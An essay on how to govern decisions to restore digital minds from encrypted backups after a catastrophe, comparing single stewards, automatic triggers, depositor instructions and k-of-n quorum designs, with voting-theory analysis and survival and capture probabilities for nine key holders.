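# Quorum-based and polycentric governance of decisions to restore digital minds

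## Restoring digital minds and why the decision might be divided

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. The term covers emulated human brains, which reproduce the workings of one person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. It also covers AI systems with moral status, meaning their interests count for their own sake. People dispute whether any digital mind exists today. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, using a slightly narrower definition of digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%.

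Because software is easy to copy, a digital mind could leave a backup, an inactive copy from which it could run again. Restoration means running a digital mind from its backup after the running copy is destroyed. An archive holds many backups. The archives discussed here are encrypted, so nobody can read or run their contents without the key.

One event could destroy many digital minds at once. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that massacring a human population ruins a country's economy, whereas hacking or replacing a digital population leaves the hardware intact for the conqueror, which gives an attacker more reason to try. If only the backups survived, someone would have to decide whether, when, and in what order to run these minds again. No authority exists to make that decision. The open questions are how to design one and whether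 any single party should be able to approve a restoration alone.

### What a backup leaves out

A backup preserves a person as they were on one date. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) explores the consequences through an imagined neighbour, Shriya, a conscious AI person with humanlike feelings who makes a backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later Shriya-2 arrives, restored from a five-month-old copy, and it seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She will have to retake her knitting course, but so far this looks more like amnesia than death.

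Schwitzgebel then considers older backups. If Shriya had been unable to afford a backup for ten years, the person who wakes would be her twenty-five-year-old self instead of her thirty-five-year-old one. If her last backup dated from when she was five, a child would wake and probably grow into somebody quite different, which Schwitzgebel thinks would be much more like death. He suggests that death may come in degrees.

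Restoration also complicates old commitments. Suppose the first Shriya promised in July to lecture in China, but Shriya-2 remembers nothing of it and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel tentatively suggests that she should perhaps honour the promise if her backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. Responsibility for crimes is a harder question. Shriya-2 could argue that if someone had installed the March copy in a second body straight away, nobody would blame that second Shriya for what the first one did in July, and that her own case differs only in the delay.

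Restoring everyone in an archive would mean different things for different people, depending on the age of their backups. Restoring a person from last week's backup is close to rescuing them, but restoring a person whose only backup is decades old is closer to creating someone new, who would then take on a stranger's debts and relatives.

### Two errors

An authority over restoration could keep minds stored when it ought to run them (wrongful storage), or run minds that it ought to have left alone (wrongful restoration).

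An authority that wrongly keeps a mind in storage can still reverse its decision, but only while the storage media and the keys last. A stored mind feels nothing in the meantime, as Shriya-2's missing five months suggest, although the world it knew goes on without it. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how long the copies might last. If each copy has a probability µ of disappearing in a given year, and the copies fail independently, the chance that all N copies disappear in the same year is µ to the power N. With µ at 1% and three copies, that is one in a million, provided that someone replaces each lost copy before the next year's losses. Over a thousand years, the risk adds up to about one in a thousand. With any fixed number of copies, the risk of losing them all eventually approaches certainty, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the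 number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of time to give a real chance of lasting forever. At a 1% yearly risk, adding one copy each time the archive's age grows fiftyfold would be enough.

Extra copies protect a stored mind less when they can fail together. In Sandberg and Armstrong's toy model, ten copies protect only as well as six independent ones if five of the ten always survive or fail together. They expect common-mode failures, in which one cause affects every copy, to outweigh chance failures in practice. Losing a key is a common-mode failure because it makes every copy unreadable at once. A mind wrongly kept in storage must therefore be restored before such a failure happens, and nobody will know in advance when that will be.

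Restoration can be wrongful if minds wake into bad conditions, for instance on hardware whose owner intends to exploit them. It can also be wrongful if the minds restored are a biased selection, such as the rich or the members of one political party, or if a single actor controls the whole process and therefore everyone restored. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a computer's owner could imprison, mistreat, copy or kill digital minds inside it without anyone outside noticing. The selection also matters politically because, as they note, minds that someone can mass-produce for a cause are incompatible with one person, one vote.

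Undoing a restoration means stopping a mind that is already running, and that mind has claims of its own. The strength of those claims depends partly on an unsettled dispute about identity. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, briefly describes the dispute. Some proponents of brain emulation hold that every running branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination is a death. Others hold that identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible in some contexts as long as the memories persist. On the memory view, an authority that had restored someone wrongly could save that person's latest state and return it to the archive. Deleting the running mind and going back to the old backup would be killing if each branch is a distinct person. On either view,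 what happened while the mind was running can't be undone, and a mind that objects to going back into storage has at least some claim to a hearing.

This difference between the errors is the main reason to make restoration hard to authorise. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay about whether anyone should create digital minds, uses a similar principle. It treats the fact that a step would be difficult or costly to reverse as a reason to demand stricter conditions before taking it. This principle supports strict conditions for restoration only while the archive is in good condition. If the disks will last only another year, a refusal cannot be reversed after that.

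### Four places to put the decision

The simplest arrangement is a single steward, one institution that keeps the archive and decides what to restore. It can act within hours, plan hardware and staff as a whole, and is clearly accountable when things go wrong. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) offers a rough precedent. In it, the AI developer promises to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. It also interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences, though it did not commit to acting on them. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it still kept the model available to paying users. Its reasons, given in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, include the model's distinctive character, its interest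 to researchers and users' affection for it. The company did not promise to do this for every future model, citing costs that rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

The parallel is loose, because retiring a model does not destroy it and Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status. Still, two weaknesses of a lone steward are already visible. Nothing guarantees the promise beyond the life of the company, and the steward uses its own judgment to choose which minds get to run. Picking one chatbot because users are fond of it may be harmless, but using affection to decide the order in which to restore a million dead people would be a biased selection in the sense above.

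An automatic trigger removes the steward's discretion. Software monitors running minds and restores the latest backup as soon as it confirms that one has been lost. Nobody can bribe or threaten the rule, its only biases are those its designers wrote in, and it might work even if every official had died in the same disaster. Science fiction writers often take such triggers for granted. In *Backup*, an entry in Orion's Arm, a collaborative fictional encyclopedia of the far future, many societies automatically restore a dead citizen unless that citizen has filed a "do not reconstitute" order.

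An automatic trigger responds to a loss regardless of its cause. If an attacker wiped a population to seize its hardware, the trigger might restore the victims on machines the attacker now controls. A false alarm would start a second copy of someone who is still alive, and Sandberg and Armstrong count errors in detecting destroyed copies among the common-mode risks. Automatic restoration is probably the best of the four arrangements for the accidental death of one person in peacetime. It looks much worse after a catastrophe, when most of an archive would matter.

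The authority could instead do what each depositor, the person whose mind the backup holds, asked. This approach has the strongest claim to respect the people concerned, much as following a will does, and outsiders don't have to judge whose life is worth resuming. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction written as a help page, describes an uploaded person who publishes standing terms on which strangers may run new copies. Most governments in the story treat the terms as equivalent to a software licence, a contract or an oath.

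However, instructions can become outdated. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied chatbots and memorials that represent the dead, which are not digital minds but raise a similar problem of consent. They argue that permission given when the system is created does not settle who inherits control later or whether the provider may change the system. In their audit of public information about 93 products, 82 offered little on consent or authority, and the same number offered little on how anyone could object, though some may have safeguards that are not public. Bostrom and Shulman add that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, especially if someone has engineered the consent.

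Instructions can also conflict with other people's interests. A reader's comment below Schwitzgebel's essay describes a woman who has filed a Do Not Restore order, but whom the police want to revive because they suspect she was murdered. And if ten thousand depositors all wrote "restore me first", the instructions could not be used to rank them. Somebody still has to read the instructions, check them and decide.

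The remaining option is to divide authority among several independent parties. The strongest argument for this is that it guards against wrongful restoration. No single party can restore a few chosen minds for its own purposes, and anyone who wants to do so must corrupt or deceive several institutions with different interests. Division can also guard against wrongful storage, since the archive can survive the failure of one company or government. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar recommendation for autonomous AI security and military forces, which they want several stakeholders to supervise and control jointly to prevent coups.

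There are serious arguments against dividing the decision. Committees are slow, and delay can do serious harm if the storage media are decaying. Responsibility is also harder to assign, since each member who voted for a bad restoration can point to the others who did, and a bad refusal can't be traced to any one member. Members who fear blame for acting more than blame for waiting will tend to wait, so a divided body may wrongfully keep a mind in storage without ever deciding to. Division also helps little if all the members rely on the same false report.

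The best arrangement depends largely on how long the archive can safely wait. If it can wait for decades, a divided body's slowness does little harm, and its protection against a self-serving restoration is valuable. If it can wait only for weeks, a steward or a trigger starts to look better. A divided body could also treat depositors' instructions as binding wherever they are clear and decide only the remaining cases, which seems more sensible than using any of the four arrangements alone.

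### One body or several

A hypothetical example is an encrypted archive of digital minds. Nine institutions in different jurisdictions each hold a piece of its key. Any five can restore the minds by combining their pieces, but no fewer can.

Each institution is a holder, meaning a person or institution with one vote, one piece of the key, or both. Each piece is called a key share and is useless without enough of the others. The threshold is the rule that any five of the nine holders can act together but fewer cannot. It is written 5-of-9, or k-of-n in general. A quorum is any set of holders large enough to meet the threshold.

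Deadlock occurs when no quorum can form because holders are dead, absent or opposed. If disaster destroys four of the nine institutions along with their shares, the remaining five can still open the archive, but only if they all agree. If a fifth is lost with its share, the archive can never be opened. Five holders can also cause deadlock by refusing, but they may later change their minds. Capture is the opposite failure, in which one person, state or faction controls a quorum, here five institutions, and can restore whomever it likes. A higher threshold makes capture harder but deadlock more likely.

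The nine-holder archive is a single body that reaches one decision and acts only when enough of its members agree. Polycentric governance instead divides power among several centres, each with its own copy of the archive and its own power to decide, which take account of one another under shared rules. Suppose three centres each hold a complete copy. If one refuses to restore a group of minds, either of the others may still do it, so a deadlock at one centre need not keep anyone in storage permanently. But a single captured centre is now enough for a wrongful restoration, and two centres acting in good faith might each restore the same person. The two designs can be combined, since each centre could have its own quorum rule.

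### What the literature covers

Writing on the governance of digital minds is recent and mostly addresses questions that come before restoration. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* discusses the conditions under which society should stop preventing the creation of digital minds, including lower risks of mass suffering and institutions able to protect such minds' basic interests. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* stresses that nobody can yet say reliably which systems are digital minds, what their interests are, or how a given policy would affect them. An authority over restoration would face the same uncertainty about any AI system in its archive, though perhaps less about an emulated human who had left a record of her wishes. The field is growing. The Digital Minds Newsletter, in *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, lists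 new training programmes and the launch of Cambridge Digital Minds, an initiative on the social, ethical and governance implications of such minds.

The literature mentions backups, usually in a sentence or two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the question of what counts as death for a being that others can bring back from stored weights. It also tentatively proposes a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later, once safety is less pressing. This assumes that someone will still be there and willing to run them again. None of these works sets out who should hold the power to restore digital minds after a mass loss, how many parties should have to agree, or what happens if those parties die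 first.

The closest description comes from the fictional setting Orion's Arm, where copy-theft is a feared crime. People there often split the decryption key for a backup into fragments and give them to separate trusted parties, several of whom must cooperate to restore the person. The Elmalthi, a people who used this method, killed themselves en masse at the news of a blight in a nearby star system. Others recovered their archive decades later, but no Elmalthi had survived and nobody had the keys. Historians in the story are still looking for emigrants who might have taken a few of the keys with them.

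## Listing the decisions and choosing who takes part

Restoring an archive takes several decisions, which differ in whom they affect and how much harm a mistake does. A single rule for all of them would treat a week's pause the same way as the deletion of somebody's only backup. The table below separates seven decisions, and its last column gives the default, which is the outcome if nobody decides. No existing body has adopted this list. Defaults matter more here than in most institutions because a catastrophe may kill many of the people who ought to decide. The defaults follow from the earlier point that a wrongful restoration is usually harder to undo than wrongful storage, as long as the archive lasts.

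| Decision | Who is most affected | Can anyone undo it? | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that the catastrophe happened and is over | Everyone in the archive, and anyone wrongly reported destroyed | Yes, until the first mind runs | The archive stays closed, and investigators look again on a fixed date |
| Restoring anyone at all | Stored minds, and the living who would share power and hardware with them | No, since a running mind has claims of its own | Wait, while the archive is in good condition |
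| Fixing the order | Those at the end of the queue | Only for those still waiting | Use the order published before the catastrophe, or draw lots |
| Approving conditions and hardware | The minds about to wake | Partly: they can move, but they have already lived through whatever happened | Nobody runs on unapproved hardware |
| Pausing further restorations | Those still waiting | Yes, at the cost of delay | The pause lapses on a set date |
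| Changing the rules | Everyone, including future depositors | Only if the new rules leave a way back | The old rules stand |
| Destroying backups | The minds in them | No | Keep everything |

Certification combines two findings of fact, and the finding that the danger is over is probably the harder one. Software that wiped a population could still be on the machines meant to receive the survivors. Technical investigators can judge this better than representatives can. But the investigators should not also decide whether to restore, because one small group could then open the archive by declaring the emergency over.

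The order of restoration matters most when hardware is scarce. If an archive holds a million minds and the surviving machines can take ten thousand a year, the last person waits a century, and a wait that long may amount to never waking. Drawing lots is a reasonable default when the parties can't agree, because nobody gains by stalling. If the default favoured one group, that group's allies could get what they wanted by blocking every agreement. A lottery could wake a small child decades before her parents, so it would probably have to draw households rather than individuals.

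"Wait" and "keep everything" are safe defaults only if somebody maintains the archive while the decision is pending. Replacing failing disks and checking copies against each other should not require a vote. Otherwise, a dispute about restoration could also stop maintenance, and the minds could be lost without anyone having voted to destroy them.

Wiping one copy at a site that an attacker is about to seize destroys nobody if good copies exist elsewhere. A depositor has the best claim of anyone to order her own backup deleted, but holders should be very sure the order is genuine, because they can't undo a deletion. An order not to restore her is easier to honour, because the backup survives if the order turns out to be a forgery.

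### Why stopping can need fewer votes than starting

It makes sense to require fewer holders to agree to stop the process than to start it. A mistaken halt usually only delays the restoration of stored minds, whereas a mistaken start may wake them under the control of whoever deceived the holders.

One individual has published a detailed specification based on this idea for a posthumous digital persona, an interactive likeness of a dead person drawn from an archive she left. It has no authority beyond its reasoning, but it is a concrete example of such rules. Trustees hold shares of the key needed to start the persona. With nine trustees, six must combine their shares to start it. Any one trustee can suspend the persona, but lifting the suspension takes five, including someone other than the trustee who imposed it. Even all nine together cannot widen what the dead person consented to.

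A suspension that is easy to impose can become a permanent veto, which matters more when the archive holds minds instead of likenesses. Under the specification, a suspension lasts until a majority lifts it, with no time limit to break a deadlock. Some archives may therefore never open, which the specification allows because forcing them open seems worse than waiting. That is easy to accept when the loss is a chatbot that grandchildren might have liked, but a stored mind could lose her only chance to live again. The pauses in the table therefore lapse, and the holder who imposed one should need others to join in renewing it.

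The other change is that the low bar for suspension should apply only to further restorations, not to minds that are already running. Suspending a likeness harms nobody inside it, but if any one holder could suspend a running person, each of the nine institutions could turn her off on its own. If people have already woken on dangerous machines, the holders should move them, and should ask them first where there is time. The next section covers how many votes each of these decisions needs.

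### The boundary problem

After listing the decisions, someone must still choose who takes part in them. A vote can't settle this, because someone would first have to choose the voters, and putting that choice to a vote would raise the same question again. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. He concluded that democracy can't solve it, because a group must already exist before it can decide anything democratically. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be sincere democrats and still disagree about which population should vote on the territory's future.

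Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* sets out the three main principles philosophers have proposed for choosing who takes part in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone the decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone subject to the decision, for instance because a law binds them. The affinity principle, the least popular of the three, gives a say to people who share a nationality, society or culture.

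Arrhenius illustrates the appeal of the all-affected principle by imagining a United States referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from one site would spread over American citizens, while fallout from the other, near the border, would blow into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they will choose the site near the border, and it seems absurd to call that a model of democracy. He also thinks that a rule limited to people whom the law binds is too narrow, since a country's laws can endanger neighbours who don't live under them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, later built the most credible version they could of this rule, the all-subjected principle, and still found problems with it.

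Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that "those affected" can't mean those whom the decision actually affects, because nobody knows who they are until the decision has been made, and the decision depends on who takes part. Suppose the holders must decide whether to restore a million minds in a data centre that would take half a town's electricity. The townspeople are affected, and should have had a vote, only if the holders say yes. Goodin's remedy is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most questions comes close to including everyone. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected" version against him.

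Goodin's version seems the safer guide for restoration, if only because the people with most at stake are those whose situation a refusal would leave unchanged. But it is no help in choosing who should take part in a particular decision. Whelan raised a related practical objection, that the all-affected principle would need a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging institutions, not a procedure to follow for each decision, much as a utilitarian can aim at the greatest happiness without calculating it before every act.

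Whelan's objection also has less force here than it does for a state. A parliament faces thousands of different questions, whereas a restoration authority faces about seven kinds and could have a different group of participants for each. Valentini's view supports this approach, since she treats democracy as justified by the values it serves in particular circumstances, so no single principle of inclusion will fit every case. Founders can specify the groups before any catastrophe. The regress remains because nobody elected the founders, but they would choose before anyone knows who will be in storage and who will be left to vote.

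### Stored minds can't take part

On nearly every line of the table, the people most affected are in the archive. They can't vote, argue or complain.

It isn't obvious that stored minds should have votes in any form. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democratic procedures express the agency of a people, so only agents can have the vote, and some beings with interests are not agents. A stored mind has interests but is not an agent while it is stored. The article turns instead to limits on what any decision-maker may do. For an archive, that would mean protecting stored minds with prohibitions that no majority could lift, such as a ban on destroying a mind's last backup without the depositor's order, rather than with votes cast on their behalf.

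Prohibitions can settle many questions, but not who should be restored first or whether a data centre is fit to live in. Someone has to represent the archived minds on those questions, and the rules must set how much influence that representative has. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, distinguishes giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part from giving each person influence in proportion to her stakes. If influence is proportional to stakes, a million people who might live again will outweigh a town worried about its electricity. Whoever casts their votes would then effectively run the authority, and a faction could gain control by corrupting that one office. Giving the archived minds a small, fixed number of seats, backed by firm prohibitions, looks less dangerous than giving them proportional influence.

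Waking somebody to ask for advice about restoration would already mean taking one of the gravest decisions on the list. The answer would also be easy to fake. Bostrom and Shulman point out that exact copies of a mind allow experiments to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect ways to exploit those weaknesses. A dishonest holder could wake the same backup a hundred times, change the pitch each time, and show everyone else only the copy that said yes. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a more promising use of saved states, in which an earlier version of a digital mind observes the effects of a later change and approves or vetoes it. By analogy, a few depositors might volunteer in advance to wake first and report on the conditions. Once awake, they would be people with lives of their own, and the selection of volunteers would also need oversight.

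### Substitutes for their vote

Instructions left in advance come closest to giving the person concerned a say. A survey experiment with 222 American adults in August 2023 provides some evidence that the public gives such instructions great weight. Participants read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. At first nobody knows what Catherine would have wanted, and only 11% of respondents called the plan socially acceptable. About half of them, chosen at random, then learned that she had agreed to such a thing while alive, and the rest learned that she had objected. The plan was acceptable to 58% of the first group and 3% of the second. The two groups' ratings differed by about two points on a five-point scale.

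When asked to imagine themselves in Catherine's place, 59% of survey respondents opposed their own recreation and 28% favoured it. The study tentatively concluded that silence should count as refusal. Filing a form takes some effort, so people with only a mild preference won't bother, and the default will apply to them. If most people would rather stay dead, a default of refusal matches the wishes of more people who stay silent, and fewer people need to file a form.

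The experiment had no control group and tested one story, and an android built from old messages is an imitation, whereas restoration runs the mind itself. The finding that wishes matter probably carries over, but I would not expect the default to. Someone who pays for regular backups presumably wants to wake up after an accident, so by the author's own reasoning, silence should count as consent if most depositors are like her. The holders can infer nothing from the silence of an AI system whose developer saved it without asking, and little from a depositor's silence about whether she would want to wake in a ruined world.

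A guardian can respond to circumstances that no depositor foresaw. Bostrom and Shulman compare existing AI systems to infants, who depend on human advocates because they can't argue for their own interests. They recommend that at least the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent digital minds, with more independence over time and eventually government regulation. The guardian of an archive would face a conflict that an infant's guardian rarely does, because the stored minds compete to be restored first, and one person can't argue both for those at the front of the queue and for those at the back. Guardians would also be hard to hold accountable, because stored minds can complain only after they are restored, which gives a guardian who has served them badly a reason to leave them in storage.

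Relatives have some claim to take part because they knew the person. In the survey, when Catherine's own wishes were unknown, her parents' agreement raised the share who found the plan acceptable from 11% to 27%, compared with 58% once respondents knew that she had agreed herself. But relatives may have inherited the person's money and not want to give it back, and after a catastrophe many of them will be in the archive too. Giving seats to communities, such as a church or a town, avoids some of these problems. However, it favours well-organised communities and leaves out minds that belong to none, which might include most AI systems.

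Surviving digital minds know what it is like to run on a given kind of hardware, and they have an interest in setting good precedents because they could be in the archive next time. But they also compete with stored minds for the same machines, and after an attack the survivors may be the ones the attacker chose to spare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. This would complicate their participation, since a one-day adjournment would feel like nearly three years to a member running at a thousand times human speed.

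An authority can use each substitute where its weakness does least harm. A depositor's clear instructions could settle whether that person wakes at all. Guardians and surviving digital minds could judge the conditions and hardware together, since both groups have reason to object if these are bad. Relatives could give evidence about what a depositor who left no instructions wanted, but have no vote on the order of restoration, because they would naturally favour their own family.

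### Authority that changes hands

Every arrangement of this kind begins with somebody's permission, and the people who gave or received it may be gone by the time it matters. Shi and DiFranzo centre their account of AI likenesses of the dead on this problem. Under what they call relational authority, the right to create, alter, share, challenge or end a likeness is spread among several people and organisations and shifts as their relations change.

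Consent and control have varied widely among chatbots and videos that simulate the dead. John Vlahos, who was terminally ill, gave about twelve hours of interviews for an oral history, which his son then used to build a chatbot. His participation was unusually well documented, but no public rule settled who would inherit control of the chatbot. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases for a company that built an interactive version of him. According to a German news report, it would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it and was unsure whether she would ever use it. Joshua Barbeau simulated his dead fiancée from her old messages, with no record that she had agreed. In 2024, strangers circulated synthetic videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang, and his father asked for their removal because nobody had consulted the family.

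In the audit of 93 products, 65 either relied on the uploader's word about the represented person's involvement or left the matter unclear. The exact count is uncertain because one researcher did most of the coding, working from public pages that were largely in English. The most important difference between a likeness and a restored person is that the restored person can take control of herself. Any authority guardians and relatives held over her should end when she wakes, and she should be able to revoke her old instructions at once.

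Shi and DiFranzo offer a useful middle position between having a vote and having no say, which they call standing. Anyone with a plausible claim may object, but nobody gets an automatic veto. The organisation must accept the objection, preserve the disputed material, state on whose authority it is acting, and explain the outcome. For example, if an archive depositor's sister believed that someone had forced the depositor to sign her instructions, the sister could get a hearing without gaining the power to keep the depositor in storage.

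### Why one vote per mind breaks down

Suppose ten thousand surviving digital minds elect one of the holders, with one vote each. If one mind uses spare hardware to make ten thousand copies of itself, the 10,001 identical voters outnumber the other 9,999 and can decide the election. A human faction would need generations to outbreed its rivals, but Shulman and Bostrom note that digital populations could compress centuries of such growth into a fraction of a human lifetime.

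Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or regulate the making of such minds. Regulation requires somebody to know what is running on every capable machine, including private ones. They accept this monitoring for society at large, but it would be hard to carry out in the months after a catastrophe, when the inspectors may be dead.

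Anyone changing the rule has to decide what to count. The two authors are unsure whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, but they suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, for example in intellectual property. Extending this to politics would give each family of copies a single vote. That works on the day of copying, but copies then lead different lives, and after twenty years two of them may agree on nothing. If copies get separate votes after a set time, a faction willing to wait has a reason to start copying its members early to gain votes.

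A more limited measure would restrict the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally, to remove the incentive for making them. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law might do this, although they hold that how a mind came into existence should not normally change its moral status. An illegal copy would keep its claim to decent treatment but lose some or all of its claim to a vote, which is hard on the copy because it did nothing wrong.

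Their proposals on stored copies cover only preservation. They want developers to keep enough information to reconstruct the most advanced current AI systems later. Ideally this would be the full state of each instance when it stops running, or otherwise whatever is needed to derive that state again, such as the trained model, the random seeds and the users' inputs. They suggest storage might reasonably take about 0.1% of the budget for running the system. They don't say whether a stored copy should count towards anyone's vote.

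Seats and voting weight probably shouldn't depend on the number of backups. A developer that followed that advice could fill an archive with millions of nearly identical records of a single model, since duplicating a file costs far less than running a mind. If backups counted, the cheapest way to capture the authority would be to deposit more of them before the catastrophe. Founders can prevent this by fixing the number of seats in advance, whatever the archive later holds. The queue needs the same protection, because a lottery by file would give someone with a thousand backups a thousand tickets. Each original mind should get one ticket, and no second copy should run until every other original has had a turn.

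## Setting how many holders must agree

The threshold must be high enough to protect people from decisions that only a few holders want, but low enough that decisions can still be made. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) compare thresholds by adding two costs. They imagine someone choosing the rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her wishes. These costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs.

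Buchanan and Tullock's example of a very low threshold is a town where any resident can order repairs to her own street at everyone's expense, so residents order far too many. Unanimity requires every voter's consent, so each voter can hold out for a better deal. Suppose one of the nine institutions that hold the archive's key refuses to agree unless its own citizens wake first. Under 5-of-9, the other eight can form a quorum without it in 56 ways. Under 7-of-9 they can do so in eight ways, and under 9-of-9 they can't. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call decision costs the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

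They see a simple majority as just one possible threshold among many, and expect a sensible group to use different thresholds for different decisions. Decisions that might let others take away people's property or rights call for something close to unanimity, because people will put up with slow bargaining to protect them. Routine public services call for a much lower threshold.

The theory fits an archive imperfectly. Unanimity protects only people who have a vote, so the nine holders could all agree to do something terrible to the stored minds. A holder that no longer exists also differs from a stubborn one, because no concession can win its agreement. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage, which could be true of nine institutions from rival blocs. It also isn't clear that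 the theory's two costs can be measured on one scale, when one might be a month of haggling and the other a million people waking under an enemy's control.

*On the Optimal Majority Rule*, a more recent paper, finds the same basic trade-off in a committee that considers randomly generated proposals until enough members approve one. In this model, unanimity causes excessive delay and a weak requirement lets poor proposals through, so the best threshold lies between them.

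### When a simple majority is best

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, compared thresholds by how often a committee member fails to get her way, either because the committee rejects a proposal she supports or because it adopts one she opposes. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, that members vote independently, and that every such failure counts the same. Under these assumptions, members fail to get their way least often with a simple majority. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

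Under a k-of-9 rule, one member's vote changes the result only if exactly k − 1 of the other eight vote yes. When members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the result otherwise matches her vote half the time. If P is the chance of that exact split, she therefore gets her way with probability ½(1 + P). The most likely split among the other eight is four against four, with a chance of 70 in 256, and her vote is decisive in that case under 5-of-9. She gets her way 63.7% of the time under 5-of-9, 55.5% under 7-of-9 and 50.2% under 9-of-9.

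Several of Rae's assumptions fail for a restoration authority. The most important is that every disappointment counts the same, since a wrongful restoration is usually harder to undo than wrongful storage. Rae allowed for this with "positional preferences", where a member may mind unwanted change more than unwanted delay. Suppose a holder minds an unwanted restoration three times as much as an unwanted refusal. A restoration then does more good than harm across the nine holders only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one, which takes seven votes. Schmitz and Tröger's *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (2010) reviews the work that followed Rae's and notes that such asymmetries can make any qualified majority the best rule.

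Proposals may also be more likely to be bad than good, or the reverse. Chebotarev (2024) studies a model in which majority voting makes a society worse off on average when most proposals are harmful, so rejecting everything without a vote would be better. When most proposals are good, accepting everything can be better than majority voting. After an attack on digital minds, the attackers might well be the first to ask for a restoration, which favours a high threshold early on. Years later, when the remaining proposals come mainly from relief agencies, the same threshold might block many good ones.

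Holders' views will also be correlated, because they read the same reports and some answer to allied governments. Rae's conclusion can still hold, because Schmitz and Tröger show that a simple majority remains best under a common kind of positive correlation, in which a member who strongly favours an option has reason to expect that others favour it too. A simple majority can fail when the losing side has much more at stake than the winners. Members who don't yet know which side they will be on can then all expect to do better under a rule that leaves the choice to chance unless one side has a large majority. Drawing lots for the order of restoration when holders can't agree works in much the same way.

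None of these adjustments accounts for the fact that Rae's voters judge their own interests, while the holders would be judging the interests of stored minds. A rule that gives nine institutions their way as often as possible is good for those minds only if the institutions' preferences match what is good for the minds.

### The odds for nine holders

Rae's members also all turn up to vote, whereas a catastrophe may kill some of the holders. If each of n holders survives with probability s, and they live or die independently, the chance that at least k survive is

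P(at least k survive) = Σ C(n, j) × sʲ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. With nine holders and s = 0.9, the chances of exactly seven, eight and nine survivors are 17.22%, 38.74% and 38.74%. Their sum, 94.70%, is the chance that a 7-of-9 quorum survives. The same formula gives the chance of capture when s is instead the chance that a faction controls any given holder.

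| Threshold | Quorum survives if each holder has a 90% chance | Quorum survives at 50% | Quorum survives at 30% | Faction controls a quorum if it has a 10% chance of controlling each holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | over 99.99% | 91.0% | 53.7% | 5.3% |
| 4-of-9 | 99.99% | 74.6% | 27.0% | 0.83% |
| 5-of-9 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| 6-of-9 | 99.2% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.006% |
| 7-of-9 | 94.7% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 0.0003% |
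| 9-of-9 | 38.7% | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0.0000001% |

The percentages for individual holders are invented, and the tiny capture figures in particular assume that holders are independent, which is doubtful for holders that can fail together (discussed in the later section on capture). The table is most useful for comparing thresholds. In ordinary times, moving from 5-of-9 to 7-of-9 raises the chance of deadlock from one in a thousand to one in nineteen. If half the holders are likely to die, the same change lowers the chance of ever opening the archive from one in two to one in eleven.

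The chance that enough holders will approve a proposal is lower than the chance that enough will survive, because survivors may disagree. Suppose each holder has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of supporting a good proposal. Each then has an 81% chance of doing both, and the chance of getting enough votes is 98.4% under 5-of-9 but only 76.4% under 7-of-9. If exactly five holders survive, 5-of-9 requires them to be unanimous. Any one of them can then withhold its vote to gain something for its own citizens, as Buchanan and Tullock predict, when the archive is least able to withstand a deadlock.

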